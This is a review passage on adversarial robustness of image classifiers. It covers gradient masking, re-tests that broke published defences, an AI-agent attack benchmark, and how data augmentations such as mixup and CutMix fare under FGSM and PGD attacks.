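A defence is any change to a classifier intended to raise its robust accuracy. The robust accuracy published for a defence depends on how hard the researchers attacked their own classifier, so other researchers often attack it again. A successful attack is strong evidence because it produces images that anyone can check. If the images stay within the stated budget and the classifier mislabels enough of them, the published figure was too high.

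An attack that fails to break a defence proves much less than one that succeeds. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack works. The robustness claim for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has held up. Athalye and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at 47% in 2018, and Croce and Hein measured 44.0% in 2020 with a broader set of attacks. The small drop makes the figure credible, but only a mathematical proof could rule out a larger one.

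### How gradients become useless to an attacker

Many false claims of robustness come from gradient masking, which the linear cat-and-dog classifier from the previous section can illustrate. Changing every value of a cat picture by 2/255 lowered its weighted sum from 0.8 to −0.4, which changed the label to "dog".

Suppose the classifier now rounds the sum to four decimal places before choosing a label. It still labels the altered picture "dog", so it is no safer than before. But the rounded sum changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of zero and returns the original picture. PGD stays at its random starting point, which almost never fools the classifier. An evaluator who ran only these attacks would count the picture as robust.

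An attacker can get around the rounding without a gradient by raising one input at a time by 2/255. Each change moves the rounded sum up or down by about 0.0004, so 3,072 trials reveal the sign of every weight. An even easier method is to apply the rounding when computing the label but not when computing the gradient. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the same problem in a neural network whose logits are very finely rounded.

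Athalye and colleagues identified three forms of masking that result from a defence's design, and found ways to attack each.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because some part of the classifier rounds its values, works in steps or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. To attack such a defence, Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier as usual but replaced that part with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They called this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

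Stochastic gradients occur when a classifier makes random choices each time it runs, such as resizing the image by a random amount. An attack step that works for one random choice may fail for the next. Attackers can address this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws before each step.

Gradients can vanish (shrink to almost nothing) or explode (grow too large to use) when a defence repeats a computation many times, feeding each output into the next round. PixelDefend has this problem because it uses a generative model to move each image, value by value, towards a more probable one before classification. An attacker can apply BPDA to the whole loop or rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the loop.

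### Three large re-tests

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed, without a proof, that their defences could withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits set in each paper. The results below use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), except those for input transformations, which use an ℓ2 budget, and cascade adversarial training, which use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015.

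| Defence | Published robust accuracy | After the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

The developers of random resizing and padding had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Expectation over Transformation (EOT), an attack of this kind, defeated the defence. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

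Authors increasingly tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of how the particular defence works. The share of defences with such a test rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018, and to nearly all by the time Tramèr and colleagues made their study in 2020. They took thirteen defences from leading conferences, one for each idea they wanted to examine, and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen below the published level. They needed no new attack techniques. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, at 8/255 except where noted:

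| Defence | How it works | Published | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | keeps only the largest values in each layer | 13.1% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | combines many networks that each answer a yes-or-no question | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (ε = 0.01) | trains several networks to differ in their predictions | 48.4% | 0% |
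| Mixup Inference | averages the answers for blends of the image with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% |
| The same, with adversarial training | | 50% | 32% |

A defence can appear robust without masking gradients if the attack used to test it is too weak. Nothing in the design of the ensemble-diversity defence suggested masked gradients, but its developers had run PGD for only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250, and 7% with three attempts per image. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 5%, and to zero when repeated.

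Mixup Inference applies mixup's blending to test images as well as training images. It appeared to add about 15 points to the 42.5% robust accuracy that the underlying network already had from adversarial training. Its developers had tested it by averaging the results of several weak attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in the attack, so that each gradient step took it into account, and nearly all of the gain disappeared.

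Some defences also made adversarial training less effective. Adversarially trained ME-Net had 32% accuracy under attack, while the same network design reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. This is probably because masked gradients also weaken the attack used during training, so the network trains on examples that are far from the worst case. Thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All had the same problem.

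Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. Because they did not adapt the attacks to the individual defences, some of the remaining scores are probably still too high.

None of the three studies sampled published defences at random, so the failure rates they found do not generalise to the whole literature. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had first selected, so they could not have picked only the easy targets afterwards. They also cautioned that a broken defence may contain a useful idea. For example, when they attacked ME-Net's underlying classifier on its own, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had never been trained on adversarial examples.

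### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

One defence shows how a promising robustness claim can fail, and how a re-test can go wrong. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to build a robust classifier without the heavy computation of adversarial training. Their method copies each image at 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels. It then adds random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour, enlarges the copies to a common size and gives them all to the network at once.

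The method also takes predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack changed the final layer's prediction from "dog" to "car", most earlier layers still gave "dog" a higher score. They therefore attached a small classifier to each layer and combined the results with a rule called CrossMax, which prevents a single layer with a very high score for the wrong class from deciding the outcome. The rule first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. It then takes the third-highest resulting score for each class and predicts the class for which this score is largest.

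Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested a combination of three such networks with the version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers at 8/255. They reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.7% and 42.7% for the best adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard. Their CIFAR-10 figure came from only 128 test images, so its standard error is about four points. As further evidence of robustness, they showed that attacks on their model produced recognisable features of the target class instead of apparent noise. Attacks on adversarially trained networks often produce such features too.

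Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack was strong enough to find errors. They retrained the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found only 60% of them. Plots of the loss showed sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when the researchers held the random choices fixed or averaged over them.

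They then trained the defence from its public code and built up a PGD attack in stages:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more random draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
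| Best of this attack and a second team's | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the attack, then testing the resulting images on the full defence. CrossMax had been hiding the useful gradients. The figures come from 100 test images and ten runs, and their standard deviations of about two points are small enough to establish a drop of this size.

An earlier version of the re-test wrongly reported robust accuracy near zero. Fort found the error and described it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change reached about 16/255 after two rounds and could have reached 160/255 after twenty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the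 mistake and corrected the attack, and the table gives the corrected results. Their new code saves the altered images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the original defence.

Some disagreement remains. The re-test did not cover the largest models, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released. Fort attacked a stronger version within the correct limit and reported a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. A true value close to that would still be less than half of the published 48%. Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as errors, because people see the new class too. A lecture audience mostly chose "road" for an altered picture of a house and "mountain" for an altered picture of the sea. But the audience saw only two such images and chose from a short list of labels, so this is weak evidence about attacks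 at 8/255 in general.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a reader suspect masked gradients, and the later re-tests provide examples of several:

- A one-step attack finds more errors than a many-step attack. The many-step attack searches more thoroughly, so it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack, which does not use the classifier's gradients, finds more errors than a white-box attack. Adversarial examples made on another network had already reduced thermometer encoding to 67%, while its developers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
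- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attack has no limit on how far it can change the image. The error-correcting defence still had nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a budget that can turn any image uniformly grey.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not lead to more errors.

A defence can show none of these signs and still have masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticised the growing habit of treating the five signs as a complete test, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network. Recognisable attack images don't rule out masked gradients either, as ME-Net and "Ensemble everything everywhere" both showed.

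Automated checks have similar limits. Talluri reports that the masking check in *AUTO-ART* was right in 92% of the cases it flagged, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked models it missed. Talluri also describes two re-tests from 2025. Kassis and colleagues re-tested diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each input, and found that its apparent robustness collapsed once they computed its gradients correctly and sampled its randomness properly. Li and colleagues found masking under some training settings in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. Results from adversarial training therefore still need checking, even though it has the best record under re-testing.

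### Automating adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences they tested. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) automated part of the work with a program that searches for a good combination of known attack components for each defence. The program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences, and did about as well or better on the rest.

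In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave the whole task to AI agents, language models that can read files and write and run code. They started with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to the arXiv preprint server over ten years and narrowed them down to 211 distinct defences with public code. They got the code from only 46 of these papers to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course that implements the same kinds of defence in short, clean code. For each defence, the agent had to alter 1,000 images by no more than a fixed amount. An attack succeeded if it brought accuracy below half its original level.

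| Model (both from Anthropic) | Course exercises broken, of 24 | Research defences broken, of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 11 |

These scores are from March 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced both models, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. The breakdown by stage is still useful because it shows that most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures came before any real attack had begun. Of the 51 research defences, it got 31 running in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have.

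An agent's failure to break a defence is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than a human expert's. An agent's successes also need checking before they count against a published claim, because Carlini and colleagues sometimes used simplified versions of a defence or settings that may not have been the best. Attacks on some of the defences had already been published and could have been in the models' training data. This probably made little difference, since giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not noticeably improve its results.

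### Defences proposed in 2026

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) calls the pattern of claim and re-test a persistent cycle. It names adversarial training and certified methods as the defences that withstand adaptive attacks. However, adversarial training scales poorly to large models, lowers clean accuracy and gives little protection against kinds of change absent from training. Certified methods usually guarantee safety only for changes even smaller than imperceptible ones, and they require a lot of computation.

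Two papers from 2026 illustrate how much testing new claims receive, though they are too few to show what is typical. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, studied the activation function, the simple curve that a network applies to its intermediate values. They found the highest robust accuracy when the curve's sharpest bend was moderate. They tested robustness only with AutoAttack and did not design their own attack. The risk that this overstates robustness is fairly low, because their networks are adversarially trained and the new curves are smooth. They also trained only once per setting, which is a bigger weakness when they compare small differences.

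The second paper, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026), makes a bolder claim with less support. Habibi and colleagues built a network from units that behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours into step. The oscillators start in random states, and the network first trains without labels. They reported 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.4% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. They compared the CIFAR-10 result with 71.3% for diffusion purification, the type of defence that Kassis and colleagues had broken the year before.

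The main test by Habibi and colleagues was AutoAttack with EOT, which accounts for the network's randomness but is not tailored to the oscillators. The same type of test had put the accuracy of "Ensemble everything everywhere" at 62% before an adaptive attack lowered it to 11%. Habibi and colleagues also looked for signs of masking. The gradient-free Square Attack left accuracy at 81.8%, above the AutoAttack result, as expected without masking. But adversarial examples made on an ordinary network reduced it to 70.6%, six points below the white-box result. They acknowledged that stronger adaptive attacks might lower the figure further.

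Another of their results should also be tested with a tailored attack. When they let each oscillator rotate in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose from 86.8% to 92.1%, but robust accuracy fell from 76.6% to 0.03%. They suggest that only the tighter constraint makes the network robust, but masked gradients in the two-dimensional version could produce the same numbers. One test would be to make adversarial examples on the four-dimensional network and try them on the two-dimensional one, much as Zhang and colleagues did when they removed CrossMax.

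## Tests of single augmentation methods under ordinary training

The most direct test of whether an augmentation makes a classifier robust is to train two networks that differ only in that augmentation, without adversarial training, and then attack both. Papers that propose a new augmentation often include a small test like this. According to *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021), the usual attack is the one-step FGSM.

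### FGSM gains for mixup and CutMix

In the paper that introduced mixup, Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, two in the ordinary way and one with mixup. Each attack could change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. For the white-box tests, they attacked the mixup network and one ordinary network using each network's own gradients, with both FGSM and a ten-step version of it. For the black-box tests, they made adversarial images using one ordinary network and tested them on the other two networks.

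| Attack | Error, ordinary training | Error, mixup |
|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 90.7% | 75.2% |
| White-box, ten steps | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Black-box FGSM | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| Black-box, ten steps | 57.3% | 40.9% |

Under white-box FGSM, the mixup network classified 24.8% of the images correctly and the ordinary network 9.3%, so Zhang and colleagues called the mixup network 2.7 times more robust. Under the ten-step attack, the accuracies were 0.4% and 0.1%, or about 200 and 50 of the 50,000 validation images, and the fourfold ratio means little because both are so close to zero. The mixup network had the higher top-5 error under this attack, 95.8% against 93.4%. Top-5 error counts a mistake only if the right label is missing from the network's five highest-ranked labels. Zhang and colleagues concede that neither network withstands the ten-step attack, although their abstract lists robustness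 to adversarial examples among mixup's benefits.

The black-box gain did remain with the extra steps, but it is hard to interpret because the adversarial images came from an ordinary network. They probably transfer better to another ordinary network than to one trained with mixup. Testing with images made on a second mixup network would have shown how much of the gain was due to this mismatch.

Zhang and colleagues attributed the improvement to smaller gradients. On CIFAR-10, they had found that a mixup network's gradients were smaller at points between training images, so its loss changed less along the path from one training image to another. But an attacker does not have to follow such a path, and the most damaging change within 4/255 rarely looks like a step towards another image.

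Yun and colleagues tested CutMix with FGSM alone, on ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet and with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 8.2% |
| Cutout | 77.1% | 11.5% |
| Mixup | 77.4% | 24.4% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 31.0% |

CutMix raised clean accuracy by about two points and accuracy under FGSM by almost 23 points, to 31%. Without a test against a many-step attack, we cannot tell how much of that 31% would have remained.

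The two papers' results for mixup give a reason to doubt the FGSM scores. Mixup networks had 24.8% accuracy under FGSM at 4/255 in one paper and 24.4% at 8/255 in the other, although doubling the budget should have lowered accuracy considerably. The networks and training runs differ, so this is only a hint, but it fits a known weakness of FGSM. Suppose that the loss on some image rises along the gradient's direction until the pixels have moved by 3/255, and then falls again. A single step of 8/255 overshoots the peak and may land where the network classifies the image correctly again, while an attack with small steps can stop near the peak. An augmentation that shapes the loss in this way improves the FGSM score without removing the adversarial examples.

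*Manifold Mixup* (2018), which blends a network's intermediate values as well as input pixels, reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under FGSM was 36.3% without mixup, 71.5% with ordinary mixup, and higher still with Manifold Mixup. Manifold Mixup did not significantly improve accuracy under PGD, and the paper notes that gradient masking makes such evaluations difficult. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020), which gives a mathematical argument for mixup's robustness, also compared mixup with ordinary training under FGSM, using 1,000 pictures of house numbers.

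The augmentations do not rank consistently under FGSM. In the results collected in *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies*, methods that blend whole images did best on CIFAR-100, while SaliencyMix, which pastes in a patch containing the most eye-catching part of another image, did best on ImageNet. The survey also cites a much lower FGSM error of 59.3% for mixup on CIFAR-100, from a paper that gave no details of its set-up.

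### Thirty methods on pictures of veins

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, *AGVBench*, on vein recognition, which identifies people from near-infrared pictures of the blood vessels in a palm or finger. They trained seven network designs with 30 methods, of which 25 alter or combine images and five change only the labels or the loss. They then attacked the networks trained on two palm datasets, TJU600 (12,000 images of 300 people) and SCUT1100 (11,000 images of 550 people).

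They used FGSM and a PGD attack with ten steps of 0.05/255, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2/255. They chose this small budget because veins have little contrast in the images. The budget is one fortieth of the usual 8/255 and less than a single grey level, so rounding would erase the change if an attacker saved the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file. The attacker must therefore be able to feed fractional pixel values directly into the network.

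These are some of the results for ResNet-18 on TJU600:

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 85.6% | 40.9% | 30.5% |
| Flips | 79.5% | 19.4% | 9.9% |
| Random noise | 85.2% | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Cutout | 87.4% | 32.8% | 16.1% |
| AutoAugment | 88.3% | 37.2% | 22.5% |
| Mixup | 93.9% | 18.8% | 4.9% |
| CutMix | 93.0% | 51.5% | 28.1% |
| Label smoothing | 94.9% | 75.2% | 70.4% |

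Mixup raised clean accuracy by eight points but lowered accuracy under PGD by more than 25. CutMix raised accuracy under FGSM but lowered it slightly under PGD. Of the ten methods that combine several images, five beat the unaugmented network under FGSM, but none did under PGD. The networks, data and budget were the same for both attacks, so only the attack can account for the reversal. Of all 30 methods, 20 lowered accuracy under PGD compared with no augmentation.

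Mixup does not harm every network. On TJU600 it lowered accuracy under PGD for three of the seven designs and raised it for the other four. Three of those gains were smaller than a point, while a small vision transformer rose from 0.5% to 5.2%. On SCUT1100 mixup lowered accuracy under PGD for five designs and raised it for two, and the same type of transformer gained 26 points. CutMix raised accuracy under PGD for all seven designs on SCUT1100. The attack was mild there, reducing the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation only from 96.1% to 89.9%, so small differences between augmentations are weak evidence of how they would compare under stronger attacks.

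Li and colleagues blame mixup's blended labels, which they think blur the boundaries between classes and make gradient attacks easier. Their own table counts against this explanation, because label smoothing also trains on softened labels and did best of all the methods under both attacks. The mixing methods also used different settings. Mixup drew its blending weight from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which makes all weights equally likely, while CutMix used Beta(0.2, 0.2), which mostly gives weights near 0 or 1 and so leaves many training images almost unmixed. Part of the gap between the two may therefore come from how strongly each method mixed the images.

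### Label smoothing and masked gradients

Label smoothing changes the training labels and leaves the images unchanged. With the setting in *AGVBench*, it lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to about 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among all the classes. This raised accuracy under PGD from 30.5% to 70.4%, a surprisingly large gain for so small a change, so gradient masking may be responsible.

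Label smoothing does not show the one warning sign, of the five that Athalye and colleagues listed, that can be checked against the published numbers. The ten-step attack found more errors than the one-step attack on all seven networks and both datasets. The other four signs cannot be checked because Li and colleagues report no black-box attack, no random sampling within the budget and no results at other budgets.

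The calibration results make it unlikely that overconfidence masked the gradient by making the cross-entropy gradient vanish. On unaltered TJU600 images, the label-smoothing ResNet-18 had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 47.9%. The network was right on 94.9% of the images, so overconfidence can explain at most about five points of that gap. The rest must be underconfidence, which means the network's average confidence was around 50%. The factor p_y − 1, which multiplies the true class's part of the gradient, is then about −0.5 for a typical image, which is not close to zero.

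The attack could fail more subtly if it maximised the smoothed loss used in training. The factor for the true class would then be about p_y − 0.9. This is positive for an image classified with 95% confidence, so the attack would raise the loss by increasing the network's confidence in the correct label. Li and colleagues say only that PGD maximised the classification loss. Confidence averaged around 50%, so few images should be affected, but an attack with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss would rule out this failure because that loss does not depend on the training labels.

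Label smoothing improved accuracy under PGD on all seven networks for both datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect varied enormously: on TJU600, accuracy under PGD with label smoothing was 69.4% for MobileNetV2, 6.7% for the small vision transformer and 0.3% for a network designed for finger veins. The gain is plausibly real at the budget used in *AGVBench*, but it would not carry over to the larger budgets used elsewhere. For example, an image whose nearest adversarial example lies 0.5/255 away counts as robust in *AGVBench* but as an error at 2/255.

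### Two scores for S²-FracMix

In *S²-FracMix*, Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) report FGSM and PGD tests of a new augmentation. Their method cuts patches from an image and keeps those that contain enough of the image's most eye-catching area. It blends each patch with a fractal pattern at 20% strength, rotates the eye-catching part by up to 30 degrees and blurs the rest. It then enlarges the patches to full size and mixes them back into the same image, which keeps its original label.

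The paper gives these error rates under attack, where lower is better:

| Training | Error under FGSM | Error under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | not given | 97.4% |
| CutMix | 88.2% | 97.0% |
| AugMix | not given | 95.6% |
| PuzzleMix | 80.5% | not given |
| AdAutoMix | 75.7% | not given |
| PixMix | not given | 92.9% |
| S²-FracMix | 72.5% | 89.2% |

The FGSM and PGD figures in the last row come from different protocols, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to extra attack steps alone. For the FGSM figure, Islam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, following the protocol of the earlier method AdAutoMix. The PGD figure follows the protocol of PixMix, whose CIFAR networks are Wide ResNets with a different training schedule. Clean accuracy is 82.7% under the first protocol and 80.2% under the second. Islam and colleagues do not report a budget for either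 attack, so the budgets may also differ.

CutMix was tested under both protocols, so its results give a rough idea of how much harder the second one is. The share of images that CutMix networks classified correctly under attack fell from 11.8% to 3.0%. For S²-FracMix it fell from 27.5% to 10.8%, which means those networks still misclassified about nine in ten images under the second protocol. S²-FracMix's lead over PixMix, 10.8% against 7.1%, is the more informative result because it comes from a many-step attack.

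The networks in the FGSM comparison are not evenly matched. The S²-FracMix network's clean accuracy of 82.7% matches that of the method's full version, which also applies mixup, CutMix and ResizeMix at random during training. The saliency-and-fractal method alone reached 81.7%. Four of the five rival networks, all except CutMix, have lower clean accuracy in the FGSM table than in the paper's main comparison, which uses the same data and network design. AutoMix, for example, has 80.0% in the FGSM table and 82.0% in the main comparison, and AdAutoMix has 81.6% and 82.3%. Neither table of attack results includes a network trained without augmentation, so the results rank the augmentations but don't show how much any of them helps.

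Islam and colleagues also argue mathematically that their method should help most against corruption and attack. They approximate the training loss and find that fractal blending adds a penalty on how sharply the loss curves in the eye-catching areas of an image. But the penalty is an average over random fractal patterns, so it can be low even if the loss still curves sharply in a few directions that an attacker could exploit.

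### Cause and effect under a weak attack

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) found that augmentations that reduced ordinary classification error did not always reduce the risk under attack. It also used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects the finished model, and found that augmented images had significantly more influence than unaugmented ones, whether or not they helped with clean accuracy or with attacks. An augmentation can therefore change a network considerably without making it safer. The paper concludes that augmentations have to suit the data, which is consistent with the differences between the two vein datasets.

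Training two networks that differ in one respect is a good way to isolate a cause if the training is otherwise identical. The attack still limits what the comparison can prove, because a stronger one might remove a reported gain. No later test, however, can raise the 0.4% robust accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' mixup network on ImageNet at 4/255.

Findings of harm have the same weakness, although it is easier to overlook. In *AGVBench*, mixup's 4.9% and the unaugmented network's 30.5% are both upper limits on robust accuracy. The 4.9% shows that mixup does not make that network robust, but concluding that mixup made it less robust requires assuming that a better attack would not bring the unaugmented network down to the same level. The results from ten PGD steps with one loss make this a reasonable guess, but AutoAttack would test it properly. None of the attack tests in the mixup, CutMix,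 *AGVBench* and S²-FracMix papers used AutoAttack, which has been available since 2020.

Repeated training also matters, because networks trained the same way from different random starting weights can differ by more than the effect of an augmentation. The attack tables in *AGVBench* give a single figure for each combination of network and method. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained five networks per method on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound images, and attacked them with 20-step PGD. They compared ordinary training, contrast changes and AugMix with four methods that train on adversarial examples. A method that combines AugMix with adversarial training produced the most robust networks. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues started from the premise that AugMix alone does not withstand adversarial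 examples.

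## Scorecards that set adversarial error beside corruption and anomaly results

Most tests of single augmentations compare only accuracy under attack and clean accuracy. A network can improve on both and still fail on foggy photographs or assign high confidence to wrong labels. Some researchers therefore publish scorecards, tables that list several reliability measures for each network, including adversarial error.

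### Why attacks have a column of their own

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a list of open research problems in machine learning (ML), explains most of the columns. It separates robustness, the ability to withstand hazards, from monitoring, the ability to notice them. Under robustness, it distinguishes rare events from adversaries. A rare event, such as a stop sign that is tilted, partly hidden or held upside down by a traffic officer, isn't intended to confuse a car. An adversary looks for inputs on which a system fails, so the rarity of those inputs in ordinary use offers no protection.

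Monitoring includes anomaly detection, which can warn an operator about unfamiliar inputs, and calibration, which helps the operator decide whether to trust an answer or overrule it.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also warns researchers against concentrating on small changes bounded by a norm. Someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the image, and malware does not have to look like a harmless program. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended tests with visible changes, kinds of attack new to the defender, and attackers who can query a system but not inspect it. They also suggested, as a possibility to investigate, that systems built for the worst case might cope better with unusual events. Nearly all the scorecards that followed kept the small-norm attack, including the PixMix scorecard that Hendrycks published with other co-authors in the same year.

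### An earlier comparison with a one-step attack

Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, a study they first presented at a 2019 workshop, had already compared augmentations on several measures at once. They trained large networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them with FGSM at 8/255, with common corruptions, and with a black square covering the centre of each image. They also measured calibration error and the error rate in detecting anomalies. All the figures below are percentages, and lower is better throughout:

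| Training | Clean | FGSM | Corruptions | Black square | Calibration | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 16.5 | 84.2 | 45.1 | 72.2 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 19.5 | 85.1 | 42.0 | 73.2 | 9.8 | 25.2 |
| Cutout | 16.5 | 91.1 | 51.7 | 27.0 | 7.7 | 28.7 |
| Mixup | 15.6 | 63.9 | 42.8 | 56.8 | 7.9 | 39.1 |
| CutMix | 14.2 | 88.9 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
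| Adversarial training with label smoothing | 26.9 | 51.8 | 51.9 | 93.6 | 8.7 | 28.1 |

Methods designed for one kind of damage helped mainly with that kind. Cutout, which blanks out squares in training images, greatly reduced the error on images with a black square but increased it under FGSM and on corrupted images. Training with Gaussian noise reduced the error on noisy images from 74.6% to 54.6% but slightly increased it on blurred ones. Chun and colleagues concluded that improving every kind of robustness at once would be difficult.

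They had more success combining methods that take little compute. The combination of Cutout, label smoothing and ShakeDrop (which adds random noise to a network's intermediate values) beat the first row of the table on every measure except anomaly detection, where it was 0.4 points worse. They argued that researchers should compare specialised defences with combinations like this one, not only with a plain network.

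The FGSM column is the least reliable part of the study. It shows mixup appearing to reduce adversarial error by 20 points, to 63.9%. In the PixMix study, a mixup network for the same dataset had 97.4% error under 20 steps of PGD, with a quarter of the perturbation budget. The two networks have different designs, but the smaller budget should have lowered the error, so much of mixup's apparent gain probably comes from the weakness of FGSM, a one-step attack.

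The weak attack also affects a summary score. Chun and colleagues averaged each ImageNet network's error over seven tests. Mixup with label smoothing had the lowest average, 58.5%, compared with 67.4% for ordinary training. Its FGSM error was 69.4%, compared with 91.9%, and this gap accounts for more than a third of the difference between the averages. A many-step attack might have raised both networks' adversarial error to nearly 100%, as it did for both kinds of network in the original mixup paper, and so removed that part of the lead.

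### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Few people who want to fool a classifier need a change that nobody can see. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attacker would have to start from a given image and alter it imperceptibly. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. A pirate streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers who want to see the fight don't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch.

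Gilmer and colleagues also described the "test set attack", in which an attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. A defence that raises clean error makes this attack easier. To show how little the standard test covers, they attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues by changing only the background pixels of its input images. They changed these pixels by any amount, which left every digit legible, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts, and required no knowledge of how it worked.

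Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued from evidence about actual attacks in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). In slides for a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which a security company's deep-learning detector had been uncertain. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training set. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that attackers had used for decades. If these pages are typical, anomaly detection matters more to this company than resistance to PGD.

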